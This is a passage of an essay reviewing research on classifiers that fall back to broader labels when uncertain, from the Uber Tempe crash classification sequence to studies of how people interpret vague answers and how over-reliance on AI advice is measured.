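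Labels higher in this tree imply fewer duties. A car that recognises a pedestrian has to avoid hitting the person and, at a crossing, let them cross. The broader label "something to avoid hitting" covers only the first duty, so a car acting on it may break the law even though the label is correct.

A car could apply the stricter duties whenever its classifier is uncertain. Mori and colleagues looked for places in the tree where this might work, which are categories with only one legal category below them. They found four but ruled out two, because mistakes about motorways and built-up areas would give the car a badly wrong speed limit. They concluded that most confusions between legal categories lead directly to a breach of the rules, and they treat such confusions as critical.

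This is a problem for fallback on the road, though the study has limits. Mori and colleagues reasoned from one country's law and didn't test a classifier or a car. They also count rule breaches, not all of which hurt somebody. Defenders of fallback can point to the broad category "avoid collision" in the same tree of categories. It is sensible to avoid anything solid in the road, whether it is a cyclist, a fallen tree or an object the classifier has never seen. A coarse answer could therefore prevent the worst outcome even when it leaves out more specific duties, provided engineers program the car to respond to it cautiously.

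Uber's engineers had done nearly the opposite with the test car that struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. It usually predicted an object's path from its past movement and a typical goal, such as continuing along a lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

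| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
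| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software was set to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

"Other" was vague but closer to the truth than "vehicle". It was dangerous because the software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was. The specific answers did no better, since both "vehicle" and "bicycle" led the software to predict that she would travel along the next lane. Fallback can also cause the same constant switching. When a program's confidence hovers around its threshold, its answers will alternate between coarse and specific, and a system that discards an object's history at each change will keep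 losing track of it.

The "other" classification was one of several causes. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

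Engineers can change the rule, and Uber did. Its revised software kept an object's history when the class changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked even when braking could only make a crash less severe. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which classified the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but because the new software recognised a pedestrian, the simulation doesn't show what the car would have done with a coarse answer such as "other".

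### Whether coarse answers stay accurate

Replacing a correct answer with a broader one never makes it wrong, even if the classifier's confidence scores are meaningless. But for fallback to be safer, the classifier must also give a broader answer when its specific guess is wrong, and that answer must be broad enough to be correct. Both depend on the confidence scores.

The tumour example can go wrong in this way. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the classifier misreads a malignant tumour and assigns 0.33 to each of three benign types. Climbing adds these probabilities together and gives the answer "benign" with 99% confidence. At the same threshold, a program that can only answer or abstain would have given no answer, and a radiologist might have recognised the tumour as malignant.

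Neither abstention nor fallback helps when a classifier is confident in a single wrong category, as it may be with an unknown breed of dog. Khokhar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a common kind of neural network is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data. They also warn of images that attackers have altered to cause errors, and of changes in the environment after training.

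Ordinary tests may not show which classifier will handle such changes best. Valmadre ran an experiment that left half of the species out of training. The design that had kept the most detail at 95% correctness did slightly better than the plain classifier on species included in training, but slightly worse on those left out. Valmadre suggests that this design had become too closely tailored to the categories in its training data.

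Defenders can fairly answer that a program that always guesses is no safer in these conditions, since it is wrong wherever a climbing program is wrong. Fallback also has an advantage over abstention in familiar conditions, where Goren and colleagues found that climbing nearly always matched confidence to accuracy more closely. But the scanner example shows that abstention can be safer in unfamiliar conditions. A hospital can reduce the risk by checking the threshold on labelled scans from the new machine before relying on the answers, though someone has to label those scans first.

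### Who gets the vague answers

A classifier can meet its accuracy target on average and still serve some people badly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this for abstention on five collections of photographs, texts and chest X-rays. They chose tasks on which classifiers tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A classifier may therefore learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

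Abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy in all five datasets, but it helped much less for the group on which the classifier was least accurate. In a task that involved judging how the meanings of two sentences relate, the classifier answered only the half of the cases on which it was most confident. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group fell as the classifier abstained more. Results in the other three datasets were mixed.

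Abstaining when unsure can lower a classifier's accuracy on a group if it is often confidently wrong about that group. Suppose, with invented figures, that it classifies 60 of 100 people in the group correctly. It is confident in 20 of those right answers and in all 40 wrong ones. If it abstains on the 40 right answers it is unsure about, only 20 of its remaining 60 answers are right, and accuracy drops from 60% to 33%.

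Climbing would avoid this drop and keep accuracy at 60%, because the 40 uncertain answers would become coarser and stay right. But 40 people would now get a vague answer, and the 40 confident errors would remain. In a group that the classifier handles well, fallback might correct most of the errors and make only a few right answers vaguer. The gap between the groups would then grow in both accuracy and detail.

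Average coverage can hide a gap between groups of patients. If answers have a coverage of 0.9 for 90 patients and 0.2 for the other 10, the average is 0.83, which looks good. Jones and colleagues left open whether unequal rates of abstention are fair, and the same question arises for unequal vagueness. Their experiments tested only abstention, so the results suggest how a gap in vagueness could arise but not how large it would be.

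Defenders of fallback can say that a true but vague answer is better than a specific but false one, especially for people for whom the classifier works poorly. "Skin lesion, see a doctor" is safer than a mistaken "harmless mole". A high rate of vague answers in one group can also alert developers to a weakness that forced guesses would hide. But people who get vague answers may have to wait or pay for another examination.

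Lowering the threshold for the affected group would give its members more specific answers, but also more wrong ones. Improving the classifier itself is more promising. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This training requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't.

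## Whether people read a coarse label as a sign of doubt

When a classifier is unsure and gives a broader label, the user may see only that label. They could read "dog" as "this is a dog, but I can't tell the breed" or just as "this is a dog". If they sense doubt and need the breed, they will look further, perhaps by asking the owner. A user who takes "dog" as the whole answer has no reason to check, and may never learn that the classifier couldn't identify the breed.

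The difference matters more to a forager whose app answers "Amanita". A forager who takes the label as a sign that the app is unsure has a reason to find out which species it could not tell apart and whether any of them is deadly. One who doesn't may think the identification is finished, and the objection that fallback makes people trust a classifier too much is mostly about foragers like this.

Users can also recognize that the program is unsure but misjudge what it is unsure about. They may think it is unsure whether the animal is a dog at all, when it is nearly certain of that, and ignore a good answer. Or they may conclude that it can't identify any breeds and stop asking it to.

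The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer from a vague answer that the speaker doesn't know more. In his example, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveller obviously needs a town and the speaker seems willing to help, so the traveller concludes that the speaker doesn't know which one. This inference works only because the traveller expected more detail. By the same logic, the label "dog" should suggest doubt to someone whose app named the breed in the last ten photographs, but not to someone who has just installed it and wanted to know what the animal was.

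### When the broader name is the ordinary one

Often people don't expect more detail, because the broader name is the one they would have used themselves. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues showed this in 1976 in experiments on what they called basic-level categories. People usually call a kitchen chair a chair, although "furniture" and "kitchen chair" are equally true. When Rosch's team asked people to list the features that things in a category share, they listed few for furniture, many for chairs and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. So "chair" gives most of the useful information in one short word. For plants and animals, the basic level was as broad as "tree", "fish" and "bird".

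A program that falls back from "Labrador" to "dog" gives an entry-level name, the kind people ordinarily use. In *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*, Ordonez, Deng and colleagues (2013) looked for such names for 500 specific ImageNet categories. They showed people ten photographs from each category and asked eight people per category what they saw. For 447 of the categories, at least three of the eight gave the same name. For example, the expert label "Grampus griseus" became "dolphin".

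They then compared the nouns that three people wrote for each of 1,000 random photographs with the five words that each of several programs offered per photograph. About 2% of the words from a classifier limited to specific categories matched something a person had written, compared with 10% for Deng's earlier fallback method, from *Hedging Your Bets*, and 20% for a new method that favoured common words. Even one person's words matched those of the other two only 35% of the time.

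Fallback brought the labels closer to ordinary speech, but often made them more general than the words people normally use. For a photograph of a horse in a field, the fallback method offered "horse", but also "equine" and "perissodactyl", the zoological term for hoofed animals with an odd number of toes. A user would hardly notice a fallback to "horse", while "perissodactyl" would stand out but might look like expertise rather than doubt. These interpretations are guesses, because Ordonez and colleagues checked only whether the labels matched the words people use.

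The same coarse label can also seem normal for one photograph and too vague for another. Ordonez and colleagues point out that "bird" is a good everyday name for a sparrow but not for a penguin. Someone who photographs a penguin and gets "bird" will probably notice that something is missing. The user's knowledge should matter too. A kennel owner expects a breed and will see "dog" as a failure, while a child may be satisfied with it. If so, novices are the least likely to notice fallback and the least able to supply the missing detail themselves.

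### How people give and judge vague answers

Users have good reason to connect vagueness with doubt, because people become vaguer when they are unsure. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, asked 40 students 40 questions about quantities and dates, such as when Boris Becker last won Wimbledon. The students answered each question twice, for example with a 3-year range and a 10-year range. They then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

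They chose the precise answer 41% of the time. Their chosen answers were right 59% of the time, compared with 32% if they had always been precise and 75% if they had always been vague. They were fairly good at choosing when to be precise. The precise answers they gave were right 50% of the time, while the ones they held back would have been right only 21% of the time.

The students' choices followed a rule much like the climbing program's. In a second experiment, another 32 students rated their confidence in every answer, and their confidence in the precise answer best predicted which one they chose to give. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, report that a simple threshold accounted for about 90% of choices, with students giving the precise answer if their confidence in it was high enough and the vague answer otherwise.

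But people stop broadening their answers sooner than a program does. Ackerman and Goldsmith imagine someone who has no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out and could be reasonably sure only of "sometime between 1880 and 1970". Their experiments let people make their answers as vague as they liked. Those who knew little about a question often gave an answer they had little confidence in, apparently to avoid one that was uselessly broad. When "don't know" was an option, they could choose that instead. A classifier that answers more broadly when unsure has no such limit, and can return "animal" for a photograph that obviously shows an animal. People seldom give one another answers like that, so the way they interpret answers in conversation is a poor guide to how they will interpret the classifier's.

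Listeners may dislike a vague answer even when it is right. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had people rank estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents learned the correct answer, 159, and then chose the better of two estimates, "140–150" or "50–300". Yaniv and Foster report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) that 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the correct answer.

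Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, people judge an error by comparing it with the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalised error = (true value − midpoint of the range) / width of the range

The estimate "140–150" has a normalised error of 1.4, which is small enough for its extra detail to make up for it. "130–132" has almost the same midpoint as "120–140" but should look much worse, because its normalised error would be 14 rather than about 1.5. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) gives an everyday example. Two people arrive for a meeting at 5:15, one having promised to come at "5:00 pm" and the other at "fivish". The first seems later because he promised a more exact time.

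The wrong estimate of UN members was off by only nine, which is close enough for most purposes, so people who preferred it might not prefer a wrong breed to "dog". A wrong name for a mushroom might not be good enough. The respondents also knew the true number when they chose. Their answers therefore show what people value in an estimate, which bears on whether they would like a classifier that falls back, but not whether they would have sensed doubt in "50–300" before hearing the true number.

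Yaniv and Foster's work on how people produce estimates is relevant to whether people read a coarse label as a sign of doubt. They asked 44 students to answer 42 questions as if a friend had asked in conversation. For each answer, the students chose from a set of scales, such as from the exact year to a span of centuries. Excluding the coarsest scale, which covered every possible answer, the students' answers contained the truth between 37% and 56% of the time on each scale, and coarse answers did no better than precise ones. The students had used coarser scales where they knew less, so the extra width only made up for their ignorance. Yaniv and Foster conclude that the width of a range signals how large an error to expect, not limits that the truth is almost certain to lie within.

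Vague answers from people are often wrong, and a user who applies this experience to a classifier may underestimate how likely "dog" is to be correct. The user will rightly suspect that the program could not determine the breed, but a well-calibrated program with a high threshold is seldom wrong when it answers "dog".

A number's roundness may also be a cue to how much its source knows. Analysts who issue round forecasts of company earnings tend to be less informed and make less effort than those who issue precise ones, according to *Forecast Uncertainty and Forecast Precision*, a working paper on how investors react to such forecasts. An investor who takes a round forecast as a sign of weaker knowledge will therefore often be right.

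All these results concern numbers, and the effects may be weaker with category names because their breadth is harder to see. Anybody can see that the range "50–300" is wide, but nothing in the word "dog" shows that it is broader than "Labrador" or that it covers 120 breeds. Goldsmith and colleagues assumed that vague words such as "reddish" work like wide ranges, but said this still needed testing. Yaniv and Foster speculated that people may store dates and quantities in nested levels, much as they store categories. That would explain why people can move between levels in both cases, but it would not make the breadth of "dog" any easier to see.

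### What soldiers make of "unknown"

Even when a label makes doubt explicit, people may not know what to do with it. Some armies have tested devices to help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. The soldier points a rifle-mounted device at a figure and sends a signal. If the figure is wearing a working transponder on the helmet, the device reports "friend". Otherwise it reports "unknown", which covers enemies, civilians and comrades whose transponders have failed.

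How likely an "unknown" person is to be an enemy depends on how often the transponders work. In a group of 50 comrades and 50 enemies, if 45 of the comrades have working transponders, the device will label 55 people "unknown", and one in 11 of them will be a comrade. If only 25 have working transponders, it will label 75 people "unknown", and one in three will be a comrade. A soldier should be much slower to shoot in the second case, even though the label is the same.

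Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested in 2009 whether people make this adjustment. They had 24 participants do a simulated identification task with and without an aid, varied the aid's reliability, and told half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how participants' response bias, their general readiness to shoot whoever the target is, changed with the aid. Participants who were told the reliability changed their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

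So even people who see an explicit "unknown" need more information to judge how much doubt it indicates. The experiment also found that participants' trust in the aid's answers correlated both with how reliable they believed the aid to be and with how much they relied on it, but that belief and reliance did not correlate directly with each other.

The finding should carry over to coarse labels in this respect, since "dog" doesn't show how often the program is right either. But "unknown" leaves out the one thing the soldier needs to know, whereas "dog" may be all that a user wanted to know. It is also clear from the word "unknown" that something is missing, while a user has to infer this from "dog" and may not.

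### Doubt in words

People respond to explicit expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another group, the phrases were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical.

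| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No expression of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person phrases had clear effects on both measures. The impersonal phrases had effects in the same direction, but the differences from the group that saw no expressions of doubt were small enough to be due to chance. People in the first-person group also checked more when an answer expressed doubt. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of those answers and 23% of the others.

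Kim and colleagues had assigned the phrases at random, so answers that expressed doubt were no more likely to be wrong than confident ones. Accuracy rose anyway, and a further analysis suggested that this was because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Almost any extra caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time, and the people without an AI did best. The same caution could easily do harm with a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

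In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it followed "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it followed "I am certain it's". After "I would answer it's", which gives little indication of confidence, they relied on it 68% of the time, as often as after "I'm fairly sure it's". If people treat a bare label like "I would answer it's", they will assume that the program is fairly sure.

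Neither experiment tested a broader answer. In Kim's, the AI gave the same yes or no with and without the phrase expressing doubt, so the effects came from the phrase, and a label like "dog" contains no such phrase. Impersonal phrases had weaker effects, which suggests that a broader label, as an even less direct sign of doubt, would have a weaker effect still. An app can also add words that express confidence. When iNaturalist gave a broader group instead of a species for the photograph of the green beetle, it displayed the words "pretty sure" with its answer. Those words fairly described its confidence in the group, but they drew attention away from its doubt about the species.

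Language models can't be relied on to add the right hedging words by themselves. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models rarely hedge and use hedging words inconsistently. In one of the studies it covers, models were asked how confident they were in their explanations, and their confidence averaged 94% regardless of the explanation's quality.

### A direct comparison of vague and precise messages

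*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people read vagueness itself as doubt. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place without being able to see the AI's pieces. A description such as "the pink piece" may fit several of them. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, often replied with a vague message that just repeated the instruction. It had placed the right piece in only 36% of the moves used in the experiment.

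The researchers showed these moves to 210 people, who rated how confident the AI sounded and said whether they would accept the move or step in. Each person saw one of five versions. Some versions added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, and some also added an expression of doubt. In one version with doubt, the researchers used the right answers to mark about half of the wrong moves. In the other, they marked every move on which the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high.

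| What people saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vague message | 85.5 | 78% | 79% |
| Precise description added | 85.7 | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with doubt on wrong moves only | 58.5 | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with doubt when the AI was unsure | 56.6 | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 30% | 65% |

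The vague messages were worded as confidently as the precise ones, and people who saw only the vague messages accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. This is the best evidence so far that people don't automatically take a vague answer as a sign of doubt, and it supports the worry that they may trust a broad label like "dog" too much.

A vague message in the game still differs from a classifier's fallback to a broader label. The AI had already picked a particular piece, often the wrong one, and a vague message concealed which. A precise description helped because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind. A classifier that answers "dog" has not selected a breed, so the label conceals no wrong choice. The people in the experiment also judged recordings, and their decisions did not affect the game. Finally, a message that repeats the user's own words may sound like agreement,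 which a label on a photograph would not.

The results for the two ways of placing doubt suggest a risk in making coarse labels look doubtful. When doubt appeared only on wrong moves, people rejected many more of those and still accepted most of the right ones. When it depended on the AI's uncertainty, acceptance of wrong moves fell by 7 percentage points compared with the description alone, but acceptance of right moves fell by 19. The AI's stated confidence on these moves was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Fallback to a coarse label also depends on the program's confidence, so if that confidence is uninformative, users who read every coarse label as a sign of doubt won't know which answers most need checking.

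## What counts as relying too much on a coarse answer

To find out whether people rely too much on a label like "dog", researchers have to score how people use it. The usual scores come from experiments in which an AI gives one definite answer and people accept or reject it.

### The usual measures

In most of these experiments, people answer a question alone, then see the AI's answer and give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. The simplest measures don't depend on who is right. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer. Other measures count how often people accept the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones.

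Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 skin conditions from photographs with the help of a classifier that always names a specific disease.

| Doctor's first answer | Classifier's answer | Cases | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | 60 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 12 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong (same mistake) | 10 | 0 |

The doctor switches to the classifier's answer in 15 of the 30 disagreements, so 85 of the 100 final answers match the classifier's. The doctor accepts 13 of the classifier's 20 wrong answers, or 65%, and rejects 8 of its 80 right ones, or 10%.

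The 65% makes the doctor look gullible, but in 10 of those 13 cases the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing the classifier's answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first. They use two formulas:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right

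relative self-reliance = right answers kept against the AI's wrong one / cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong

This doctor scores 12/20 (60%) on the first and 7/10 (70%) on the second. The doctor corrects 7 of the classifier's mistakes but rejects 8 of its right answers, so the final answers are right in 79 cases, one fewer than with the classifier alone.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the formulas on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was 30%, meaning people turned down most of the advice that would have corrected them, and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance hardly changed.

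Measuring reliance takes two figures because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A single total can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved overall reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

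Reliance on an AI has to be measured from people's behavior, because their own ratings of how much they rely on it are a poor guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), those ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice.

### Why these measures fail for coarse answers

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these measures on questions with a fixed right answer, where people can only accept or reject the advice. Coarse answers don't fit this setup because they leave the specific answer undecided.

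Suppose the doctor's classifier can now fall back to "skin cancer". A patient has melanoma, and the doctor's first answer is basal cell carcinoma, a more common skin cancer that grows slowly and rarely spreads. The classifier answers "skin cancer", and the doctor keeps the original diagnosis. The formula for relative AI reliance counts this as rejecting correct advice, although the doctor's diagnosis is consistent with the classifier's answer.

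If the doctor had started with "psoriasis" and switched to "skin cancer", the formula would count the switch as a success, whether the doctor then ordered a biopsy for the next day or booked an appointment in three months. Researchers could instead count "skin cancer" as wrong because it isn't a full diagnosis, but then a doctor who accepted it and ordered the biopsy would count as over-relying.

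One partial remedy is to split the question into steps. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) studied 233 people who used an AI to check claims that combined several facts, and measured how much they relied on it at each step and for the final verdict. Working in steps helped people when the AI's advice was misleading, but did not improve results overall.

For the skin patient, researchers could ask separately whether the condition is a cancer and which cancer it is. The usual formulas work for the first question. The classifier has given the doctor no answer to the second question to accept or reject, so researchers have to record whether the doctor investigates further.

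### Four mistakes with a classifier that falls back

The simplest form of over-reliance is accepting a coarse label that is wrong. For example, a classifier labels a melanoma "inflammatory disease", and the doctor prescribes a cream. The usual measures of over-reliance include this mistake.

The doctor can also treat a correct but broad label as final. The classifier answers "skin cancer", and the doctor writes that in the notes and puts the patient on the ordinary waiting list without trying to find out which cancer it is. Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens next. If the clinic sees everyone with suspected skin cancer within a week, the doctor loses little by not looking further.

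A less obvious mistake is to assume the case is the most common type in the category. For example, a doctor who reads "skin cancer" might treat the case as basal cell carcinoma because that is the most common kind. The usual base rates don't justify this, because the classifier's fallback changes the rates among the cases that get the broad answer. Suppose 100 patients each have one of two skin cancers, and the classifier correctly names the disease when the case is clear.

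| | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Share with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Classifier names the disease | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Classifier answers "skin cancer" | 20 | 15 | 43% |

The classifier has already picked out most of the typical cases, so melanoma is about twice as common among the patients who get the coarse label as among all 100. A doctor who goes by the overall rate will underestimate the danger. The size of the effect depends on these invented figures, but the effect occurs whenever a classifier recognises the common member of a category more easily than the rare ones.

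Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a similar way of using prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. The user divides the probability among the listed candidates according to prior beliefs about how common each one is, and ignores what the list reveals about the case.

The last mistake occurs when the classifier gives a specific answer, and a doctor can make it even after handling every coarse answer correctly. After seeing the classifier answer "skin cancer" in difficult cases, the doctor assumes that it names a specific disease only when that diagnosis is reliable, and stops checking those diagnoses. The classifier then labels a melanoma "psoriasis" with high confidence, and the doctor prescribes a cream.

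The worry that fallback makes people trust the whole system too much is mainly about this misplaced trust in specific answers. Unlike the other three mistakes, which affect only patients who get a coarse label, this one can affect patients who get a specific label. The errors people then miss are ones the classifier made confidently, which fallback cannot prevent.

A study that includes only uncertain cases can't show whether broad answers make people trust specific ones too much, because a classifier that answers broadly when unsure would never give a specific answer. Researchers need to show two groups the same confident answers, including some wrong ones. In uncertain cases, the classifier should answer broadly for the first group and guess for the second. If the first group checks the confident answers less often or accepts more of the wrong ones, the broad answers have changed how people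 treat the confident ones.

Common experimental methods could hide this effect. Schemmer and colleagues chose their reviews so that an AI that was 86% accurate overall was right on only half of them, and they gave no feedback during the main task. This produced many cases of wrong advice to study but gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The two-step procedure is also a problem because it makes the doctor examine every photograph before seeing the classifier's answer, and a doctor who trusts the classifier too much might skip that examination in practice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding alone first may reduce over-reliance.

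Researchers should also count errors across all cases, because fallback can make people careless and still leave them better off. In the earlier kennel example, a classifier that always guessed got 30 of 100 breeds wrong, including 6 of the 60 on which it was confident. If its user checks half the answers at random and catches every error among them, the user misses about 15 errors, about 3 of them among the confident answers. With fallback, a user who checks nothing misses all 6 errors among the confident answers. That is twice as many as before on those photographs, but the total falls from about 15 to 6, provided the user doesn't guess a breed when the answer is "dog".

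### Comparing people with an ideal user

Counting the wrong answers that people accept also has the more general flaw of judging decisions by hindsight. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees a photograph with features that usually indicate melanoma but sometimes psoriasis. The doctor acts on a diagnosis of melanoma, and the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The diagnosis was wrong, but the decision was sound given what the doctor could know. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

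*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal user. The ideal user has the same information as the real person, knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. Guo and colleagues also calculate how well the ideal user would do if they had to follow the AI as often as the real person did, but could choose the best cases in which to follow it.

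For the doctor with 100 patients, suppose that the available information would let an ideal user settle all 30 disagreements correctly.

| Who decides | Disagreements in which the classifier's answer wins | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30 of 30 | 80 |
| The doctor | 15 of 30 | 79 |
| Ideal user who must follow the classifier as often as the doctor | 15 of 30 | 85 |
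| Ideal user | 20 of 30 | 90 |

The doctor falls 11 cases short of the ideal user. Five of these come from following the classifier too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other six come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each number by the most that combining the doctor and the classifier could add. Here that is 10 cases, the gap between the classifier alone and the ideal user, so the reliance loss is 0.5 and the discrimination loss is 0.6.

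On this definition, over-reliance means following the AI more often than the ideal user would. The doctor therefore under-relies on the classifier, despite accepting some of its wrong answers. Telling the doctor to be more sceptical because of those answers could make the results worse.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how much a person's accuracy depends on which of an AI's answers they follow. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions, and a person follows it on exactly 7 and overrides it on the other 3. The person scores 100% if those 7 are the ones it got right, but only 40% if they include all 3 it got wrong. Someone who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would score 58% on average.

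Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people used an AI to answer questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) covers an experiment in which the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value possible in the task, but the decisions of people who saw those predictions contained only 30%.

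In Guo's method, the ideal user can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. When the AI gives a coarse label, the ideal user should instead choose between actions. Hullman and colleagues show how to count gathering more evidence as one of these actions, with its own penalty.

Suppose that an urgent appointment has a loss of 30 for any patient, while a routine one has a loss of 0 for basal cell carcinoma and 100 for melanoma because of the delay. An ideal user who sees "skin cancer" knows that 43% of such patients have melanoma. A routine appointment therefore has an expected loss of 43, so the ideal user chooses the urgent one. A doctor who assumes the overall melanoma rate of 20% expects a loss of only 20 and chooses the routine one. That choice is a mistake even when the patient turns out to have basal cell carcinoma.

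The same reasoning shows when users can justifiably check specific answers less. In the kennel example, fallback cut the share of wrong breed names from 30% to 10%. Suppose each check carries a loss of 5 units and always finds an error if there is one. If an undetected error carries a loss of 40, the expected loss without checking falls from 12 to 4, so the ideal user stops checking. If it carries a loss of 100, the expected loss falls from 30 to 10, so the ideal user keeps checking. A user who stops checking is therefore over-relying only in the second case.

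Under this standard, it is hard to decide what the ideal user should know. The label "skin cancer" doesn't show the 43%, and a doctor who has just started using the classifier has no way to learn it. Hullman and colleagues raise the same problem for prediction sets, which don't show which candidates are more likely. They describe one user who treats all the candidates as equally likely and another who picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Both would choose the urgent appointment here, but they could choose badly if the consequences of a wrong choice were different.

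Researchers could therefore calculate two standards, one for an ideal user who knows the true rates and one for a user who knows only what the screen shows. If doctors meet the second standard but not the first, the designers should show the rates before anyone blames the doctors for relying too much on the classifier.

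## The argument that fallback breeds over-trust

Supporters of fallback also expect it to make people trust a classifier more. Linderman and colleagues based their fallback method partly on the "intuition" that a correct but less specific answer gives users more confidence than a specific but wrong one. They present this as a benefit but didn't test it on users. Valmadre starts from the same intuition but warns that the added trust could be harmful.

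Extra trust does harm only if users check the classifier's answers so much less that more errors go unnoticed than before, even though the classifier makes fewer. For this to happen, fallback must remove errors that users would have noticed, seeing fewer errors must make users trust the classifier more, and that trust must make them check less.

Much of the evidence comes from older research on cockpit automation and target-spotting aids, so its relevance depends on how closely those systems resemble a classifier that gives broader answers when unsure.

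### Errors that users can see

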